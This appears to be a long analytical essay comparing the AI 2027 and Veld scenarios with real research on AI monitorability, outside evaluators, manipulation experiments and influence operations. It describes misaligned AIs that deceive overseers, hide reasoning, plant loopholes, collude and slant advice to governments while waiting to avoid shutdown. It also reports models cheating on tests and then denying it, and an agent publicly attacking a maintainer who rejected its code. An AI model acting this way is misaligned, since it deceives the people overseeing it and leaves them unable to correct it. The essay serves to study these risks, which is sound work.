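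Agent-4 could defeat the method by planning further ahead. If it had stored a detailed cover story in its memory months earlier, every version would know it. It could also tell only simple lies, because answering "no" when asked whether it is hiding anything takes no coordination. It would have more trouble refusing to explain anything to experts who doubt that the work is beyond them. Agent-5 might get away with refusing, because more of its work really would be beyond them. The researchers also need old versions that the model hasn't altered and enough time for long interviews.

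Real models don't reliably admit misconduct when asked directly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July 2026 and caught all five cheating. Most would not admit it when asked. A single denial is therefore very weak evidence, which is a good reason to compare many detailed answers. AISI knew the denials were false because it had other evidence of the cheating, whereas OpenBrain's researchers had to work out the truth from contradictions between answers.

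### The decline of visible reasoning

After Agent-4 is shut down, OpenBrain rebuilds its research around chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Its new model, Safer-1, has to think in English, and the company avoids training those thoughts to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. Its chain of thought is valuable evidence because the model writes it to do its work rather than to report to its overseers. This approach also slows research, since Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

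Real developers have had this kind of evidence for some time, and researchers warned early that they might lose it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) pointed out that further reinforcement learning could make reasoning drift away from readable language. Rewarding final answers that look good may also make the reasoning look good, because largely the same weights produce both. Even using the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training could, over many rounds, favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

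*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a safety case relying on a model's written reasoning would have to show that the model writes its reasoning out and doesn't encode hidden content in it. The text doesn't need to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. The model can reason silently about harmless tasks if tests show that it can't do so for dangerous ones. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how much the model can do without writing anything down.

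AISI's December 2026 results showed that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The best model AISI had previously tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and silently solving a mathematics problem isn't the same as silently planning to deceive someone. Still, a safety case can no longer assume that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything hard.

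Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this difficulty as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to leave things out, and gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The results show that it would be easier for models to hide their reasoning than it was, but not that they are doing so now.

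AISI had expected some decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might become harder. In December, the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than anticipated.

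In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) give an explanation that makes the trend look hard to avoid. They studied OpenAI's training process and found that models do more without written reasoning when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8, for example, is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity because a model that predicts text better is usually more capable.

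Some changes to a model's architecture also allow more silent reasoning. draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling its reasoning. They call both of their measures imperfect proxies, but expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. This is a direct problem for OpenAI because monitorability is central to its safety cases.

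Ordinary progress erodes the evidence even if no AI sabotages anything. A company that wanted to preserve it might have to accept a weaker model, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer at the same time. However, this becomes harder to confirm as their reasoning reveals less.

Some evidence suggests that training can reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method measures this as mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict the output with 90% accuracy in either case, about 0.47 bits remain,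 so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

The method was tried on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor, and it made all three more monitorable. It doesn't use a monitor in training, so it shouldn't directly teach a model to fool one. But reasoning can predict an output well without revealing the motive for it. A model that sandbags could write a plausible but flawed argument, followed by the flawed answer it supports, and score highly.

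### Outside evaluators

Outside researchers have also begun to work inside a real AI company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

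METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report on how much AI is speeding up research at the company, is an early test of these terms. It begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could reveal whether they depended significantly on redacted material.

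That reason may well be sound, but the redactions leave governments and the public in roughly the position of the Oversight Committee, which hears conclusions but can't examine the evidence behind them. Governments and the public have to trust METR's judgment, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The right to disclose redactions still helps considerably, because readers know that something is missing, whereas OpenBrain's committee has no idea what Agent-5 has kept from it.

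If a company could also delay publication, an evaluator's warning might come too late. In *AI 2027*, a delay of a few weeks could last longer than the time between the leaked memo and the deployment of Agent-5.

Access like METR's mainly protects against a company that misleads outsiders. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. In the race ending, however, OpenBrain's leaders are deceived, and an evaluator who knew everything they did would see the same false reading from the same interpretability tool. Evaluators would have to produce their own evidence, for instance by questioning stored versions of a model or building separate tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR agreement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

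## Advice to company and government leaders

Test results can help a leader judge whether an AI is safe, but they can't settle whether to sign a treaty, how many weapons to build or which senator to bargain with. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 influences such decisions as an adviser from December 2027, and most of its advice is excellent.

### How Agent-5 becomes indispensable

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell this part of the story over about six months. It has six steps:

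1. Powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, which is still expensive and restricted. For classified matters they use separate groups of copies on extra-secure machines. Agent-5 has secretly built loopholes into these copies so that they can pass on useful secrets.
2. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee anyone has ever had, at 100 times the speed.
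3. Officials come to depend on it. Losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend.
4. Agent-5 begins to slant its advice and trade favors. It might tell one politician what a certain senator wants and suggest that the two work together.
5. Officials who refuse to use it lose ground to rivals who do. Other people call them luddites or dinosaurs, while Agent-5 itself stays gracious.
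6. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

In these scenarios, only the secret loopholes, slanted advice and traded favors require a misaligned AI. Officials would also spend hours a day with an equally useful honest adviser, come to depend on it and accept most of what it recommended. They therefore couldn't tell from their growing reliance which kind of adviser they had.

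The slant in Agent-5's advice is mild. Critics in the story point out that it arguably downplays arguments for actions that would go against its interests, which human advisers do all the time. It mostly follows the rules, and would blackmail an official only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. Agent-5 thinks it could plausibly launch a coup already, but humans could probably still shut it down. Compared with that risk, it would lose very little by waiting a few years, so it prefers to work through existing politics.

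The favors Agent-5 arranges between politicians have to be mostly real, because a politician can phone the senator involved and check. Agent-5 has an advantage because it hears privately from both of them. Human go-betweens also hear from both sides, but none is the daily confidant of nearly the whole senior government.

It is harder to believe that people who abstain from using Agent-5 would lose out on this schedule. The United States holds party primaries in the first half of 2028 but no general election, so few politicians could lose their seats to a better-advised opponent in that time. Abstainers would have to lose influence inside the government, in policy arguments and in competition for the president's attention. That seems plausible if Agent-5 gives its users better plans within hours.

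Leaders form the habit of accepting an AI's recommendations while those recommendations are good, so nobody finds out whether they would notice and reject a bad one. If they would, accepting nearly every recommendation is less alarming than it sounds.

### The arms build-up

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months there will be weapons that can resist all of these. Senior officers are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up Agent-5's integration into the military anyway. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States.

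By this time, Agent-5 and the Chinese model DeepCent-2 have secretly agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. Neither has to lie much about the threat, because once both countries start building, each AI's warning about the other country becomes true, and satellites would confirm it. A skeptical general who checked the warning against independent intelligence could end up more convinced.

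Fact-checking therefore protects leaders less here than it does against an adviser who makes things up. Leaders would learn more by asking whether the other side was already building when the warning came, and whether it would accept a deal instead. In the story, China had offered a deal months earlier and the Americans had turned it down, so Agent-5 is pushing leaders in a direction they already favor.

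### Whether the story needs superhuman persuasion

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected readers to object that no text on a screen could make them betray their country. They answer "Well, maybe!" in Appendix O, on "superpersuasion". But they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person to do this, and they leave superpersuasion out of the story. Agent-5 uses ordinary corporate politics and lobbying instead.

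In these scenarios, the misaligned AI has some advantages over other lobbyists. It gives better advice than anyone else, reacts to news faster and predicts more accurately how events will play out. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why they should trust it, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that story very quickly. Officials also have other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

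AI 2027 claims that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a "typical corporate lobbyist". This is mostly right about charisma, but it leaves out Agent-5's access to leaders and lack of competition. A typical lobbyist gets an occasional meeting, and usually someone else is lobbying for the other side. Agent-5 talks to most of the country's leaders for hours a day and has no comparable rival in Washington. Even a mediocre lobbyist would be formidable in that position. The story depends much more on OpenBrain's near-monopoly on useful advice than on Agent-5's charisma.

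In one scene, Agent-5 does seem to need more than a lobbyist's skill. By 2028, even people who are suspicious of it and know the arguments against trusting it often become less wary after long conversations with it. The plot would work without this scene, since hardly anyone in power listens to those people by then.

Other people make much stronger claims about persuasion. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. An older claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way past someone determined to resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested a version of this in 2002 with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer, and the other as a gatekeeper who can let it out. They exchange text messages for at least two hours,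 and the gatekeeper wins by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won three of the five games he played as the AI. In the footnote to Appendix O, Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite later games by the blogger Tuxedage, in which the AI player won some and lost others.

Some people find it amazing that a gatekeeper ever loses the game in which a human plays an AI trying to talk its way out. To lose, gatekeepers must concede that they would have let the AI out, and the game is aimed at people who were sure nothing could make them do that. The AI player's wins are therefore decent evidence that such confidence can be misplaced, even against a human opponent.

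AI-box experiments can't show how often an AI would succeed with a typical official. The few players were volunteers, Yudkowsky's conversations remain secret, and giving in during a game releases nothing dangerous. A gatekeeper also decides alone in one sitting, whereas an official can take more time or ask a colleague. But an AI adviser's task is easier than the boxed AI's in one way, because the official wants its help and isn't trying to resist.

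In a later experiment, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, persuaded people more often than humans who were paid to succeed, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. The quiz takers had little at stake and no staff to check the answers for them, so the result doesn't establish that AI can outperform professional lobbyists. But it does make the assumption that AI could match a lobbyist's skill look modest.

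### Advice in Veld's scenario

Veld's 2026 scenario assumes a larger role for persuasion, but its AIs also mostly tell leaders things they are ready to believe. Deep-1 encourages doubts about the American tests of Agent-4 among the experts China's leaders rely on, so it never has to win an argument with the leaders themselves. The leaders may even see those experts as an independent check on the AI.

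In November 2027, Agent-4 writes directly to political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says that it could help them catch up in technology and military strength, and that they could watch everything it did and switch it off if it ever acted against the national interest. It warns that any country that declines will fall behind those that accept. It also mentions to leaders it thinks are open to temptation that they could use it for personal and political gain.

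The letter works partly because much of it is true. These countries are falling behind, and the United States has far more computing power. But the promise that a government can switch Agent-4 off is misleading, because its weights are already all over the internet and it is good at hacking.

The US government responds with sanctions and a generous counteroffer. It sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for other governments and offers them a strong version of Elara-3, provided they let American inspectors search their datacenters for Agent-4. Many countries accept. More than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they think the offer would leave them dependent on the United States. They begin using Agent-4 cautiously for low-stakes tasks.

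Agent-4 then creates more demand for its own services. It helps hackers, terrorists and other criminals, and some governments start using it for policing and cyberdefense, where it quickly reduces crime. As tensions rise, many governments put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Leaders hand over more power mainly because their problems have become worse, and less because of better arguments. They don't know that Agent-4, their adviser, is making those problems worse.

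The aligned model, Elara-3, also persuades American leaders to change course. After Iran's strike on the Elaris datacenter in December, they are tempted to ignore further threats. Elara-3 argues that this might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as humans do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but doesn't escalate further.

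Officials in all of these governments would have much the same experience of hearing a capable adviser explain why the obvious policy was wrong, but the advisers differ in what they disclose. Elara-3 reports its whole negotiation with the other AIs to the White House, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments about the arms treaty but not about the deal to divide up space. Veld expects that governments consulting Elara-3 will eventually pursue their interests more effectively, while the others make increasingly poor decisions. That divergence would be useful evidence, but it could easily come too late.

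### A small push over many decisions

An adviser can have a large effect without winning every argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI advises a minister on 100 separate proposals, each of which would have a 50% chance of approval if the advice were honest. If the AI slants its advice and raises that chance to 55%, the minister approves 55 proposals on average instead of 50.

Five extra approvals are hard to notice because the number of approvals varies by chance. Under honest advice its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the slant moves the expected result by one standard deviation. An auditor who treated 59 or more approvals as suspicious would wrongly accuse an honest adviser about 4% of the time but catch the slanted one only about 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the slanted adviser while wrongly accusing an honest one 5% of the time, the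 auditor would need roughly 600 decisions. Even then, the auditor would have to know the approval rate under honest advice, which in practice nobody does.

The AI can also choose which decisions to influence. If it advises honestly on 90 of 100 proposals and raises the chance of approval from 50% to 80% on the ten it cares about, it adds only three approvals on average. Those three could easily matter more than the other 97 decisions combined.

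A second, independent adviser makes the slant much easier to find, because the minister can compare two recommendations on the same proposal. Suppose two honest advisers would agree on 90 of the 100 proposals and split the other ten evenly. The AI gets its five extra approvals by changing ten recommendations from no to yes, half of which the minister accepts. If those ten are a random sample of its negative recommendations, the expected results are:

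| Recommendations | AI is honest | AI is slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 46 |
| Only the AI says yes | 5 | 14 |
| Only the second adviser says yes | 5 | 4 |
| Both say no | 45 | 36 |

If neither adviser favored approval more than the other, a split of 14 to 4 or wider in the same direction would occur about 1.5% of the time. The minister also gets a list of 18 disputed proposals to examine. If hearing an objection halves the chance that the minister follows a changed recommendation, the five extra approvals fall to about three.

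The comparison doesn't show which adviser is slanted, since the second one might be too negative. It also fails if the second adviser shares the AI's slant. Two copies of the same model would change the same recommendations and still agree.

### Experiments with a misleading adviser

Anthropic researchers ran an early test of this kind in 2024. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, Benton, Wagner and colleagues asked people to make a fictional business decision from written materials, with help from an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant to steer people toward the wrong decision without seeming suspicious. A more aggressive version misled more people but also aroused more suspicion. Agent-5 manages this trade-off by being patient. The models tested were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly useful as history.

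Larger effects appeared in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), in which Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. One was neutral. Another had a hidden aim of steering them toward harmful options, and the third had the same aim plus a set of explicit psychological tactics. These are the shares of people who shifted toward a harmful option:

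| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim added between 26 and 30 percentage points, at least five times the effect in the invented example. The tactics added nothing, which suggests that a capable model doesn't need instructions in how to manipulate people. But the participants were ordinary people making hypothetical choices about matters such as purchases and personal conflicts. A minister may be harder to steer, because ministers have staff, and opponents with a reason to expose their mistakes.

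Fisher and colleagues studied decisions closer to those made in government in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on political topics and, in another task, played a mayor dividing a budget among public services. Some consulted a model with an undisclosed liberal or conservative slant. These participants moved toward the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the relationship was weak.

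Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a much larger study, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. It covered public policy, finance and health. The model could manipulate people when researchers told it to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behavior. The results varied by subject and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting those tactics is an unreliable way to monitor for manipulation. A monitor that counts them might also miss Agent-5's slant, which consists mostly of leaving arguments out.

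These experiments support the claim that a model with a hidden aim can influence the people it advises, but in each case the researchers supplied the aim. None of the experiments tested senior officials over months of daily use, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Officials would have more chances to notice manipulation, but they would also have more time to come to trust a model whose advice is mostly excellent.

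### How leaders use AI now

Some leaders already ask AI for advice. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often used AI services for a second opinion. This is a modest role for AI, and a fairly safe one as long as the first opinion doesn't also come from AI.

Executives can get worse advice than they realize from a model with no hidden aim. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and half talked to one another. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than the other group. The study tested only one forecast about one company, but it is an example of advice moving a whole group of leaders in the same direction without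 anyone intending it.

AI probably influences governments more through the staff who prepare information than through conversations with ministers. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), government employees and contractors have used Anthropic's ordinary Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) to automate intelligence work that once took whole teams, including searches of surveillance databases. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, not fundamentally changing whom governments target. This is evidence that AI has access to government work and that governments increasingly rely on it, but not that it has changed important decisions. But if a model slanted a report, the minister reading it might not know that AI had helped write it.

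A dispute in Washington offers a partial test of dependence on an AI company. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a reported months-long dispute over certain military uses of Anthropic's AI. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi.gov, a site that gives agencies access to AI models. In March, the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk.

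Agent-5's users find the idea of losing it almost unbearable, but the Trump administration was willing to give up Claude over a disagreement with its maker. Agencies could turn to other American suppliers, so giving it up was easier than it would be for a government with only one good adviser, but the six-month phase-out suggests that some agencies couldn't stop using it immediately. Since the dispute wasn't about bad advice, it offers little evidence on whether officials would notice slanted advice.

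Company leaders may have a stronger AI adviser than any government does. Axios reported in August that Anthropic planned to keep a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, for internal use only. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. There is little public evidence on whether executives at AI companies consult such models about strategy. If they do, an official relying on a released model would have a weaker adviser.

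### Anthropic's assessment of the risk to governments

Anthropic has considered whether its models could do what Agent-5 does. One of the eight pathways in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) is "decision sabotage within major governments". In this pathway, a model that can significantly shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that ability to influence government actions in its own interest. Anthropic believes most of the risk lies in the use of its models at AI companies, and that governments account for a large majority of the rest.

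Anthropic gives three reasons to expect that Claude Opus 4.6 won't do this, and rates how much each reduces the risk:

| Reason | Rating |
|---|---|
| The model has no consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions | Strong |
| Governments make more limited use of the model than Anthropic does | Moderate |
| Government users would have a fairly good chance of noticing suspicious reasoning or inexplicable recommendations | Weak |

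The first reason matters most because Anthropic thinks a model would have to slant what it showed to many officials and advisers, over many interactions, without making them suspicious. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances couldn't keep this up. This is a good reason to doubt that such a model could run a gradual campaign like Agent-5's, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could influence a few very important decisions, like the ten proposals in the invented example.

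There is also fairly little direct evidence about governments. Anthropic relies on "a few very lightweight assessments" to conclude that the model's goals wouldn't change in a government setting. It can see little of how governments use its models, which makes realistic tests difficult. For the same reason, it can't fully rule out that an adversary has planted a hidden behavior that would appear only in government use, though it thinks this is unlikely.

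Governments' caution about adopting AI could fade quickly. Anthropic expects governments, and legislatures in particular, to adopt new technology cautiously, partly because AI models don't have a reputation for being highly reliable. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains that reputation, and the caution disappears within months.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusions would be called into doubt by credible reports of any language model heavily influencing high-stakes decisions in a major government where Claude is deployed. The February report has nearly the same condition. The condition is sensible, but it sets no threshold for "heavily", and influence that officials hadn't noticed would be unlikely to produce credible reports.

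Whether Anthropic assesses this pathway has depended on how widely it releases a model. In April, Anthropic left every pathway based on outside use out of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview because few customers had access. It included the pathway again in August, arguing that customers use its models less, and more conservatively, than it does. Mowshowitz finds many of the eight pathways almost "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, though he adds that the worst real-world villains have often behaved that way. His more serious objection is that ruling out the dangers the company has already thought of provides little assurance about the others.

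### Rival advisers and vested interests

A skeptic of the scenario could reply that no adviser, human or AI, is the only one a leader hears from. A president hears from staff, generals, donors and party leaders, and a slanted recommendation usually threatens somebody's budget or career, which gives that person good reason to look for its flaws. The dispute over Claude supports this view, since much of the US government stopped using a useful AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

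This objection is strong as long as the other voices are independent. It also explains why an AI that only flattered officials would probably do less damage than Agent-5. A flattering AI would tell each official what they wanted to hear, so its errors would partly cancel out across a divided government, whereas every copy of Agent-5 pushes in the same direction.

In *AI 2027*, the staff, the generals and the party leaders are all consulting Agent-5, so a president who asks ten people for advice may hear Agent-5's opinion from all of them. Vested interests aren't much of a check either, because many of them benefit from the arms build-up. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the new factories, and displaced workers get extremely well-paid jobs there.

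Buying AI advice from several companies would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the advice is independent. In Veld's story, three AIs from different developers, two of them misaligned, all advise their governments in 2028 to keep to the arms treaty. A leader who consulted all three would have heard the same advice, even though the two misaligned AIs wanted the treaty because it protected their secret claim to most of space.

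Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest safeguards for political advice from superintelligent AI, though they are concerned with a person using the AI to seize power. Developers could publish the principles their models follow when giving advice. They could also give broad groups of people access to the same capabilities, so that no faction has a much better adviser than its opponents, and allow the most powerful uses only if many humans, helped by their own AIs, oversaw them. Equal access would help against an adviser like Agent-5 only if some of the opponents got their advice from a different model.

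## Influence on public opinion

Leaders depend on voters, customers and journalists, so an AI can also influence a leader by changing what those people think. In the scenarios, the AI does this in three ways. It runs many disguised accounts to make an opinion look more common than it is. It argues for a position while talking with its own users as a chatbot. It also makes products so useful and pleasant that people stop listening to critics, even if nobody has answered their objections.

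| Story | Route | Who directs it | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the October vote | Volume | China and Russia | Turn Americans against AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Popularity | Agent-5 | Gain autonomy and outlast its critics |
| Veld's scenario | Volume and conversation | Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Discredit the finding that Agent-4 is misaligned |
| Tegmark's *Life 3.0* | Popularity, then persuasion through news media | A human team with an obedient AI | Win elections and weaken governments |

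In *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI. They add to the outcry over the leaked memo, which helps the people who want to restrain Agent-4. OpenBrain is already unpopular by July 2027, when 25% of Americans approve of it and 60% disapprove.

Agent-5 later wins people over without much argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the 2027 holidays as a time of great optimism, with a booming economy, friendlier politics and wonderful new apps. Earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes haven't come true, so people discount the new ones. In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but the AI manages the transition so well that they are happy to be replaced. People make fun of safety researchers. Some of the researchers admit that they were wrong. Others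 still object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, and are told that nothing bad has happened so far.

In AI 2027, it is partly fair to dismiss critics of Agent-5 who wrongly predicted disaster from weaker models, because they have earned some distrust. But Agent-5 is deliberately waiting until humans can no longer stop it, so a year without disaster doesn't show that the critics are wrong about it.

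In Veld's scenario, the misaligned AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 use chatbots and tens of thousands of well-disguised bots during November 2027 to spread the claim that the United States shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. They only partly succeed. After the December treaty, the official line is that the fears about Agent-4 were overblown, but many people in the countries that use it still worry about relying on an AI they don't fully trust.

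### Tegmark's media empire

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team, the Omegas, who build an AI called Prometheus and keep it off the internet because they fear it will escape. Prometheus first earns them money through online piecework and then makes popular films and series. The Omegas use the profits to set up technology companies and news channels. The channels win trust with good reporting before they promote a political program that includes lower taxes, smaller government and less military spending.

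Tegmark describes how this persuasion leads to a transfer of power. Politicians who support the program win elections and cut public services, and companies that the Omegas secretly control take over much of the work. Eventually an alliance of these companies does most of what governments used to do. Tegmark explains how changing public opinion leads to power more completely than either of the newer scenarios, but his account depends on elections in many countries, and Agent-5 has only months.

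Prometheus does what the Omegas ask, so the story is mainly about people using an obedient AI to gain power. They build trust before they try to persuade, much as Agent-5 does.

### Disguised accounts

Social media accounts can only influence people who see their posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016 with human staff. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the views of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If an operation with that distribution got 100 million views from 10 million users, the top 1% would see an average of 700 posts each, and everyone else would see about three.

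AI could make an influence operation much cheaper and harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different tones, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. These swarms could evade older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. They could also create a false consensus, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and one model could run a hundred accounts that agree.

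This is a reasonable account of how Veld's bots might work, but not evidence that they would. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and don't report an experiment with a swarm. Cheaper content wouldn't get the Russian operation's posts to people who weren't already following it, although accounts that join communities and adapt to them might.

Reports of "AI bots" often leave out who chooses the goals. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes between networks of invented personas still largely directed by people and swarms that revise their own intermediate objectives and reassign tasks. The state propaganda in *AI 2027* probably belongs with the human-directed networks, whereas Veld's bots need no human direction.

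Mass-produced text could also reach overseers through other AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that gathers text for training language models. An official who never saw any of these sites might still encounter their claims in a chatbot's answers.

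### Machine-written comments to regulators

Public comments are a more direct use of volume because they go straight to the overseer. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry accounted for 8.5 million, and a college student who opposed repeal generated 7.7 million with automated software. The commission repealed the rules, as its majority had wanted to do from the start.

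Language models made fake comments harder to recognize. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people whom Weiss asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done.

In 2025, a consultant opposing limits on gas appliances used CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to send Southern California's air quality agency more than 20,000 comments. When the agency checked with a few of the supposed senders, some knew nothing about the comments. The agency's board rejected the limits 7–5. The comments could have mattered in such a narrow vote, but business groups were also lobbying against the limits, and nobody has shown that the comments changed a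 member's mind.

People directed the software in each of these cases. American federal agencies have to consider the significant points in public comments, but they don't have to count comments as votes. A million copies of one argument should therefore carry little more weight than one copy, unless officials take the number as a sign of public opinion.

### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

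Accounts can also target an overseer personally. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass politicians, journalists and whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life. If the AI could drive away the person who might stop it, it wouldn't have to change public opinion.

In February 2026, a single AI agent did something like this on a small scale. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his territory.

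The agent's anonymous owner later came forward and denied having ordered or reviewed the post, but had given the agent a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. If this account is true, a person set up the agent but nobody directed the attack, and this is the only one of these real cases where an AI seems to have chosen its own target. The attack still isn't evidence of a hidden long-term goal, because the agent was trying to get its code accepted and had instructions to be stubborn.

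Shambaugh didn't accept the code, but he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Many people in his position would have had less experience of public argument. A maintainer is also an overseer in a modest way, since he decides what goes into software that many people use.

### How persuasive a conversation can be

Unlike an ordinary post, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

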